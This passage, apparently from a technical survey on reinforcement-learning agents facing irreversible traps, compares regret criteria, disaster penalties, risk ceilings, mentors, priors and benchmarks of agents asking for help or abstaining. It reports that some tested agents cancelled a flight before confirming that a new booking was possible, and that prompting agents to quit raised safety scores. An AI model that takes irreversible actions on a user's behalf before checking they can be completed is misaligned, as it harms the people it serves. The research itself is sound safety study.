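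| Regret against a mentor, run separately | learner's start | time steps | penalises if the mentor avoids the trap, otherwise permits | do as the mentor does | the mentor's time and mistakes |
| Matching a mentor from the current history | learner's current history | nothing | permits | either | no protection from the agent's own mistakes |
| Chance of catastrophe alone | no comparator needed | chance | penalises | stay | 1/2 per step in G |
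| Reward under a risk ceiling | learner's start | chance | penalises above the ceiling | go with a small probability | most of the extra reward in G |
| At most k mistakes, few abstentions | learner's own inputs | nothing | permits up to k disasters | stay if k = 0 | possibly endless abstention |

Most criteria that penalise disaster start the comparator in the same state as the learner. Criteria that move the comparator to the learner's current state don't penalise it for having entered a trap. Penalising disaster doesn't guarantee that the learner will be cautious, though, as the row for worst-case regret shows.

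### Forgiving a disaster and requiring one

Asymptotic optimality permits disaster, because an agent that has gone in B counts as optimal from the next step on. It also requires disaster, because an agent that never goes fails in G.

If the agent is certain that it is in B, asymptotic optimality no longer requires it to go, and it can stay forever and be optimal. But it could also go on the first step, knowing exactly what will happen, and still count as asymptotically optimal.

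The demand comes from G, and sublinear regret from the start makes the same demand there. The difference is that sublinear regret also forbids going in B, so no policy meets it in both worlds. Asymptotic optimality is achievable in this example only because B forgives what G requires. This takes some of the shine off Leike's argument that asymptotic optimality is the one objective criterion that agents can meet. He states the drawback himself, in a formulation he credits to Toby Ord: where mistakes can be permanent, an agent either gets caught in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal. (The "lock" action from an earlier section is an exception.)

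### What one guarantee implies about another

Without further conditions, neither asymptotic optimality nor sublinear regret implies the other, though Cohen and colleagues are broadly right to call asymptotic optimality a much weaker requirement.

Suppose an agent can earn 1/2 per step for as long as it likes, or take an irreversible offer of 1 per step for 100 steps and nothing afterwards. At γ = 0.99 the offer has a value of 0.634, so an agent that accepts at once is optimal under discounting, and therefore asymptotically optimal. Over 10,000 steps it earns 100, while the best policy waits until the last 100 steps to accept and earns 5,050. An agent that never accepts earns 5,000. Its undiscounted regret is 50 however long it runs, but its discounted value is 0.134 below the optimum at every step, so it isn't even weakly asymptotically optimal.

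The first half of this example illustrates Leike's warning that a short-sighted agent, even a fully informed one, can have linear regret if the world doesn't let it recover. In recoverable worlds, optimality in mean implies sublinear regret if the discounting is suitable. But sublinear regret doesn't imply optimality in mean, even in recoverable worlds. For example, the slot-machine player from an earlier section who pulls the worse arm only on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has sublinear regret, but is neither strongly optimal nor optimal in mean.

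Similar gaps exist in problems that restart after every episode. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) shows that a PAC bound, which limits the number of episodes with a loss above ε, doesn't imply sublinear regret. With ε = 0.1, an agent may lose 0.05 in every episode, or 50,000 over a million episodes. Sublinear regret doesn't imply a PAC bound either, because large losses can recur forever if they become rare enough. A uniform-PAC algorithm limits the number of episodes with a loss above ε for every ε at once, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that this gives a regret bound that holds with high probability.

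A bound that holds with high probability, say in 99% of runs, places no limit on the other 1%. In an environment with traps, those could be the runs that end in disaster. *Unifying PAC and Regret* proves that an algorithm can satisfy a high-probability bound and still have linear expected regret.

Low Bayesian regret under one prior does not guarantee low regret under another prior or in unlikely environments. For any deterministic Bayes-optimal agent, Leike constructs a world where the agent's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven, then a second prior that gives this world a probability of 99.9%. Under the second prior, the agent's expected value is at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action gets at least 0.999.

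Asymptotic optimality doesn't ensure low Bayesian regret either, even without traps. In another of his examples, one slot-machine arm always pays 1 − ε, one of n others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. With n = 100, ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the Bayes-optimal agent keeps pulling the reliable arm and has a regret of 0.1 over 100 steps. Thompson sampling searches for the arm that pays 1 and has a regret of about 50.

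Avoiding every catastrophe does not guarantee high reward, since an agent that never goes avoids them all in both worlds. Low regret, however, limits early disasters. If regret from the start in B is 0.001 at γ = 0.99, then the chance that the agent goes within the first 69 steps is at most 0.4%. Low regret does not limit late disasters in this way, because discounting means they add little to regret.

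### Mistakes that the learner could not foresee

The oldest disagreement is over whether to penalize a learner for past errors, and it dates to Hutter's remark about fairness in 2000. Suppose two learners face Kosoy's pair of worlds and only one happens to pick the action that leads to heaven. They had the same information and reasoned equally well, so a measure of learning arguably shouldn't score them a lifetime's reward apart. Ignoring past errors also shows how well a learner uses what it has left, as in the example of the second surgeon.

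Plaut and colleagues object that an agent in hell then counts as a success. They consider this way of measuring regret a less obvious form of the assumption that all errors are recoverable.

The two examples support different criteria. In Kosoy's pair, the agent has no safe first move, so penalizing it for bad luck doesn't help a designer choose between algorithms. In stay-or-go, the agent does have a safe move. It can't know that going leads to 0, but it knows that going might do so, and that it couldn't return. A criterion that forgives the loss afterwards removes most of the agent's reason to hesitate.

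A designer can count only avoidable regret by comparing the learner with a Bayes-optimal agent that has the same prior, which subtracts the floor from Bayesian regret. Under this measure, neither first move adds regret in Kosoy's pair at even odds. In stay-or-go with a 40% chance of G, staying adds none and going adds 0.1, whichever world turns out to be real.

That would settle the matter if everybody accepted the prior. Without one, subtracting the minimax value of 1/4 from worst-case regret doesn't distinguish going at once from never going, because both exceed it by 1/4. A comparator that must keep a way back does distinguish them, but minimizing worst-case regret against it means staying, however likely G is. Either a prior-free criterion that avoids both problems or a proof that none exists would settle the dispute. Until then, counting the loss from a trap against the agent seems the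 better default for a deployed machine, because its owner bears that loss whether or not the machine could have foreseen it. Own-path regret can still serve as a second score that measures how well the agent learns.

### A price, a ceiling or a ban

Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, give one example in which catastrophe is a finite loss and one in which it may be infinite. In the first, someone who has forgotten about a concert in another city can hire a business jet or take a cheap connecting flight that may arrive too late. Missing the concert wastes only the price of the ticket, so the cheap flight is the rational choice. In the second, a climber on Everest may count death as an infinite loss. Every route up then has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't rank them. Kolobov and colleagues therefore select the routes with the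 highest chance of success, then choose the one with the lowest cost among them.

A finite penalty for dead ends is appealing because it makes all decisions comparable, but it is harder to define than it looks. Suppose the penalty is 100, and a state's only action costs 1.01, reaches the goal with probability 1%, and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost from that state is 100.01, so it ranks below a dead end even though the goal is still reachable. Raising the penalty doesn't help if the action's cost rises with it. Kolobov and colleagues solve this by letting the agent give up at any time and incur the penalty.

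They also show that, for a planner that knows the probabilities of a given problem, a high enough finite penalty gives the same policy as an infinite one. But a learner's probabilities change, and the required penalty changes with them. In stay-or-go, if G has a probability of 99.9%, a one-off penalty of 499 (in units where perfect reward forever is worth 1) makes staying exactly as good as going. At 99.99%, the penalty has to be 4,999. No single finite penalty rules out going at every probability of G.

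A ceiling on risk is practical because a designer can state it without assigning a penalty to disaster, and an inspector can check it without knowing the agent's rewards. But it produces odd choices. Suppose that G has a probability of 90% and that the overall chance of the trap may not exceed 1%. The agent should then go with probability 10%, even though randomizing only makes it take the gamble less often and doesn't improve the gamble. With a penalty for disaster instead of a ceiling, the agent would go for certain if the penalty were below 4 and never if it were above.

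Cohen and colleagues list several other ways to make an agent risk-averse, including limiting the variance of future reward. A variance limit fails here because a 10% chance of hell has the same variance as a 90% chance.

A ban can be justified even when no event is infinitely bad. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut let an agent either abstain, for a reward of 0, or act, for a reward of at most 1 that may fall steadily as the situation becomes less familiar. Every possible loss is finite, but if very unfamiliar situations are so common that the average distance from the familiar is infinite, an agent that always acts on the first round has infinite expected regret. The agent can avoid this by acting only in fairly familiar situations, which amounts to a partial ban derived from ordinary reward.

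The paper's second theorem shows the limit of this remedy. Suppose every situation the agent meets over T rounds is at distance T from anything familiar. The agent then can't tell whether acting always earns 1 or is disastrous. If those two cases are equally likely, its average loss is about T/2 if it never acts and at least (LT − 1)/2 if it acts even once, where L is the rate at which reward falls with distance. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, it loses about 500 either way.

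One way to test whether someone really believes in a ban is to ask if they would let the agent go when the chance of B is one in a trillion. Most designers would probably say yes, which means they actually have in mind a finite penalty for B or a ceiling on its probability. The climber in the Everest example also accepted some risk by leaving home, a choice the example leaves out. The choice between a penalty and a ceiling depends more on the facts of the case. A penalty makes sense if a crash destroys one vehicle in a fleet of thousands, because losses average out. If a single disaster would end the whole enterprise, losses can't average out, and a ceiling on the total chance of disaster is easier to defend.

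None of these rules helps an agent that can't represent the risk. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves this for planners that predict only the average result of an action. Suppose a task lasts at most 100 time units, crossing some ground takes 20, and a detour takes 24. In one world the crossing is safe. In the other, the agent has a 10% chance of getting stuck permanently, so crossing takes 28 on average. By construction, the planner's predictions of the average result are identical in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both and loses 4 units in at least one. An average score can likewise hide a catastrophe rate, which is a good reason to report the two separately, as *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* does.

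### One life and the long run

Defenders of guarantees in the limit don't claim that anybody cares about the limit itself. Leike writes that precise regret bounds or PAC rates would be ideal, but that they are impossible in fully general environments without further assumptions. He leaves open what a good criterion would be. Requiring success in the limit does at least expose agents that would fail even with unlimited time, but it also rejects agents that stop exploring for good reasons.

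Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, extend the complaint to finite-time measures. Regret, PAC and uniform-PAC bounds limit either the total loss or the number of bad rounds, so they allow an arbitrarily bad policy in some late round. In a clinical trial, that could mean giving the ten-thousandth patient the worst treatment. Their alternative requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss in every round t stays below a limit that shrinks as t grows. If the limit shrinks at the best possible rate, this guarantee implies near-optimal uniform-PAC and regret bounds, but those bounds don't imply it.

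Algorithms that permanently discard inferior arms can achieve the best rate, about 1/√t, but optimistic algorithms can't. With two arms and δ = 1%, one of these discarding algorithms has a limit on its loss of 0.054 in round 10,000, ignoring constants. In round 10 the limit is above 1, the largest possible loss, so it rules out nothing. An agent with one life needs a tight limit in the early rounds, because the algorithm must try both arms before it can discard one. If either arm is fatal, the guarantee for later rounds can't protect the agent.

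Discarding arms is also risky, because the agent may discard the best one and never return to it. Liu and colleagues note that an algorithm with their guarantee can't also keep its expected regret sublinear at every horizon. A designer has to choose between an agent that may occasionally return to a bad arm and one that has a small chance of settling on the wrong arm forever.

A theorem with explicit constants would largely end this dispute if it proved that both the chance of disaster and the lost reward stay small over a realistic lifetime. The catastrophe bounds of Plaut and colleagues have the right form because they apply to a run of known length, but in the earlier example the bound on the risk over a million steps was still 30%, even with a mentor. No such theorem is possible for an unaided agent in stay-or-go, because its worst-case regret is at least 1/4 at every horizon.

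## Where the knowledge needed to avoid a trap comes from

An unaided agent in stay-or-go can't do better because it can't learn what happens when it goes from anything it sees while staying. The agents that did better in earlier sections all had an extra source of information, such as an advisor who never entered traps or a light whose colour depended on the world. The light helps only an agent that knows which colour is more likely in which world. An agent that took red as the sign of the good world G would go once reds outnumbered greens by five, which is certain to happen eventually in B.

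Staying forever also requires the agent to know that staying is safe. In Kosoy's pair of worlds, it knows of no safe action, because one of the two actions is fatal and the agent can't tell which. The same problem arises whenever two worlds look alike up to an irreversible step and require opposite choices at that step. An agent that reliably chooses well in both must have information that its own trials couldn't give it.

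Any criterion that penalises disaster and that an agent can meet therefore depends on outside knowledge, and the choice of criterion partly determines who supplies it. With Bayesian regret, whoever writes the prior supplies it. With regret against a mentor, the mentor does, and with a recoverable region, whoever certifies that the agent starts inside it does.

### What each source has to supply

Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions behind existing guarantees into three groups. Most theorists assume that errors are recoverable, either because someone periodically resets the agent or because it can always return to earlier states. This group also includes own-path regret and asymptotic optimality, which forgive past errors. A smaller body of work gives the agent prior knowledge, such as a list of the actions that cause catastrophe or a fully safe policy. The least common assumption is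 external help, such as a mentor. Plaut and colleagues claim only that a mentor is a natural assumption where resets and reversibility are unavailable, not that it eliminates the heaven-or-hell problem.

Their own guarantee needs similarity between situations as well as the mentor, although this taxonomy doesn't treat similarity as a separate group. They point out that Ortner and Ryabko used a comparable assumption in 2012, in a setting with infinitely many states and recoverable errors, and obtained a regret bound with the same exponent as theirs. This suggests that the slow rate comes from having to generalise across a large space, not from the traps.

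| Source | What somebody has to supply | What can happen if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverability | a world where no mistake lasts | the agent explores until it falls into a trap |
| Prior | probabilities for a set of worlds that includes the true one | the agent enters the trap confidently, or never gives up a bad habit |
| Safe policy | a way of acting that is safe wherever the agent may need it | falling back on the policy causes the disaster |
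| Mentor | a safe choice whenever the agent asks | the agent copies a fatal mistake |
| Similarity | a distance under which nearby situations are about equally dangerous | the agent reuses a safe answer where it is fatal, and doesn't ask |

A safe policy and a similarity measure can sometimes replace the mentor. Plaut describes the algorithm from *Learning When Not to Learn*, in which an agent either acts or abstains. Acting earns a positive reward in a fully familiar situation, and the reward falls by at most L per unit of distance from there. If L = 1, a single trial at distance 3 therefore loses less than 3. The agent divides situations into bins, acts in the nearby ones until it has enough evidence that a bin is bad, and always abstains further out. It explores further when the horizon is longer. Its regret is sublinear if the situations are independent draws from one distribution. But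 under that condition, a loss never affects which situations the agent meets next, however large the loss is. The agent can therefore learn by taking losses in this model, which it couldn't do with a trap.

### Prior or mentor

Plaut and colleagues object mainly that Kosoy's method assumes finitely many states, so an agent with enough time could ask about every one. They argue that real-world situations never repeat exactly. They add that the method requires computing a Bayesian posterior, which is intractable without strong assumptions, such as Kosoy's finite list of hypotheses.

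Even a finite list of hypotheses soon becomes unmanageable. There are 10²⁰ possible worlds with ten states and two actions in which each action has a fixed result in each state, because each of the 20 combinations of state and action can lead to any of ten states. Kosoy's algorithm updates the probability of every hypothesis on every step. At a billion updates per second, one step would take about 3,000 years. Her regret bound also grows with the number of hypotheses, so guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 in every one of these worlds would require a horizon of more than 10¹²⁶ steps. This figure assumes that the advisor takes an optimal action at least a tenth of the time and that the bound's unspecified constant is 1.

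Kosoy defends assuming prior knowledge on the grounds that nobody can avoid traps without it. She doesn't consider the assumption strong, because people already have the knowledge for any task that a person can do. The hard part is getting it into the agent. She would rather have a person pass it on while the agent works than write it all down, because much of what people know is intuitive and hard to formalise. On this view, an agent with a mentor still relies on prior knowledge, which the mentor supplies.

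Plaut and colleagues write that their agent begins with no prior knowledge. It starts without data or probabilities for different worlds, but it knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and it can measure how far a new situation is from those it has asked about. Local generalisation, the assumption that the mentor's answers remain nearly safe in similar situations, also excludes every world where danger begins abruptly between two situations that the agent measures as close. A Bayesian could exclude those worlds by giving them zero probability, so a similarity assumption is arguably a kind of prior, although it doesn't specify how likely the remaining worlds are.

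Not having to say how likely they are is a real advantage, because the designer needn't decide whether G is more probable than B. It doesn't make the computation easy, though. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm has to work through a fine grid of candidate policies, which they acknowledge is expensive. The assumption is also rigid. A Bayesian who gave abrupt dangers a small probability could respond to signs of one, while an agent that has excluded them can't. (A dogmatic prior can be just as rigid in practice.)

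Both sides rely on prior knowledge but disagree about which kind people can supply correctly. A mentor seems the better choice when one is available, because a surgeon, for example, can probably pick a safe next step more reliably than anyone can assign probabilities to 10²⁰ worlds.

But a mentor can't warn the agent about a danger the mentor doesn't know about. A pilot who knows nothing about volcanic ash may fly into an ash cloud, and would tell the agent to do the same. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent only with its mentor, so an agent that follows this pilot has no regret. Kosoy's sane advisor never makes such a mistake, but only because the definition requires every action the advisor takes to be safe, even when nobody could have known of the danger. An agent with a cautious prior might do better than the pilot if the prior gave some probability to unfamiliar clouds being deadly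 and the agent had a safe way around them.

Mentors can also be slow to answer. Plaut suggests that the agent do nothing or follow a fallback policy until the mentor answers, but then somebody also has to supply a safe policy.

### When a model averages the disaster away

An agent may also be able to get this knowledge from records of what happened to others, including disasters. It can learn a model from the records and use it to plan, if the model preserves the information about danger. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* proves that a common type of model may not preserve it.

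These models predict a compressed numerical code for the agent's next camera image after an action. Training minimises the squared error of the predictions, so when an action has several possible results, the model predicts their average. For an agent crossing thin ice, the prediction lies somewhere between having crossed and having fallen through.

The theorem concerns two worlds with the same average predictions. Crossing takes T steps in both if nothing goes wrong, but in the dangerous world the agent gets stuck permanently with probability p. An episode lasts L steps. For any planner that knows only the average predictions, the expected time lost relative to the best policy, added up over the two worlds, is at least

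p(L − T)/2

rounded down to a whole number.

The example in the previous section, with L = 100, T = 20 and p = 0.1, gives 4. If instead L = 50, T = 10 and p = 1/2, and a detour around the ice takes 20 steps, the detour wastes 10 steps in the safe world and crossing wastes 10 on average in the dangerous one. A planner that crosses with probability q loses 10(1 − q) steps in the safe world and 10q on average in the dangerous one. These losses always add up to 10, and searching longer or replanning more often doesn't help.

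The construction is partly contrived, because crossing in the safe world leads to a real state whose code is exactly the average of the codes for "crossed" and "fallen". Few actual environments are likely to contain such a state. The theorem shows that averages can be insufficient, but experiments are needed to find out how often this matters.

The paper's remedy, called CoLaP, leaves the model unchanged and adds three components:

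- **Sampled futures.** The planner draws eight possible futures for each plan instead of using one average.
- **Time to goal.** It scores each future by how long the agent would still need to reach the goal, not by how close it is. Training pushes the estimated time between two situations upwards unless the records contain a path from one to the other. No recorded agent ever climbs out of the ice, so the estimate for getting out rises towards a cap of 50 steps, even though nobody labelled the falls as failures.
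- **Branching.** A plan can continue differently depending on what the agent observes on the way.

In nine simulated tasks, CoLaP succeeded 66.8% of the time on average, compared with 45.4% for the model's published planner and 60.0% for the next best method. In four of the tasks, a planner with a single prediction succeeds at least 99.5% of the time when the hazard is switched off, so failures there are mostly due to the hazard:

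| Planner | Average success in the four tasks |
|---|---|
| One average prediction, scored by distance | 55.4% |
| Eight sampled futures, scored by distance | 61.9% |
| One average prediction, scored by time to goal | 67.9% |
| Eight sampled futures, scored by time to goal | 88.9% |
| The same with branching | 91.4% |

Foreseeing a possible fall helps little if an agent that falls near the goal scores almost as well as one that reaches it. Branching adds little in these tasks because falls come without warning. It is more useful when the agent can gather information first, as in a task where a switch shows which of two doors is locked. With a perfect simulator in place of the learned model, branching raised success in that task from 59% to 87%. The paper also proves that branching helps only if the agent observes something useful before the irreversible outcome, which cannot happen in stay-or-go.

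CoLaP did badly at handling objects. It succeeded at pushing a block past a pit 13.5% of the time, compared with 42.0% for an agent that only imitated recorded actions. The planner mostly failed at this task even without the pit.

The training data had to contain many disasters. In one task, a robot arm broke in 21.6% of the 10,000 recorded episodes used to train the model. That many breakages is acceptable in a simulator but not in an operating theatre. The method also can't distinguish a state that is impossible to leave from one that just happened never to be left in the recorded episodes.

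### Asking too late, or about the wrong thing

An agent with a mentor has to notice when it needs help. Plaut and colleagues' theorem assumes that the agent can measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, but experiments suggest that this is far from true.

Plaut's research agenda describes tests in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the experimenters moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. In the tests the agent could ask for help, and a mentor then took over for the rest of the level. Two established detectors of unfamiliar inputs, Ensemble and SVDD, did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. The two best methods were to ask when the agent's preferred action had a low probability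 and to decide at random on every step whether to ask. Asking on random steps works because an agent that has missed the coin stays in the level longer and so asks more often. It also requires the wrong goal to be harmless, as the wall is in CoinRun, because if the wall were a trap, the agent would often ask too late.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), an earlier version of this work, found that the agent asked for help most often at the right-hand wall and rarely when it came across the coin, even though the coin's position was what had changed. The agent was mostly asking about the wrong thing, but asking still improved its results.

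Large language models carry some information about their own uncertainty. Plaut and his co-authors gave 15 models multiple-choice questions from five datasets. Models tuned for chat were poorly calibrated, meaning that answers with a probability of 90% were not right 90% of the time. Answers with higher probabilities were still more likely to be correct, and this relationship was stronger in more capable models. A designer could use these probabilities to decide which cases to refer to a mentor first, but couldn't assume that a 1% probability of disaster meant a 1% risk.

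In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a weaker model keeps updating its estimate of the probability that it will eventually succeed, and hands over to a stronger model when handing over has the higher expected value. The regret bound depends on how well calibrated these estimates are, so this way of asking for help also needs a good prior.

Agents can also stop instead of asking. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks with tools and told them they could quit. Detailed instructions on when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Merely mentioning the option raised safety by 0.17. The experiment didn't test a prompt that urged caution without offering the option to quit, so some of the improvement may have come from the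 reminder to be careful.

An agent that stops only after taking an irreversible step has not avoided the trap. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents hold back when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and hold back in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models stayed below 50%. Some agents cancelled a flight before finding that they couldn't make the requested new booking, and only then reported a problem. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but general progress may not be enough to fix this, because the ability to hold back was largely independent of the ability to complete tasks.

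*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. The agents completed 75–89% of tasks within three attempts when given all the information, but 4–24% when they had to decide for themselves what to ask. In the database tasks, one model's questions covered 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% with just the task description. Agents often discover what they don't know only after starting work, which is harmless if exploring only reads a database but dangerous if it changes something permanently.

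An agent that recognises its uncertainty must still decide what to do next. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent act without asking if some action is acceptable under every remaining interpretation of the request. It should ask when each interpretation is feasible but no action is acceptable under all of them. If the request is impossible, it should propose the smallest permitted change to it. They found that language models can recognise uncertainty and still choose wrongly among these three steps. Similarly, Kosoy's agent acts alone only if its advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis.

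Training can improve this judgement. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions that resolved the gaps. It then asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work. The reward relied on people who had created the gaps and recorded the answers, and wrong guesses during training did no lasting damage.
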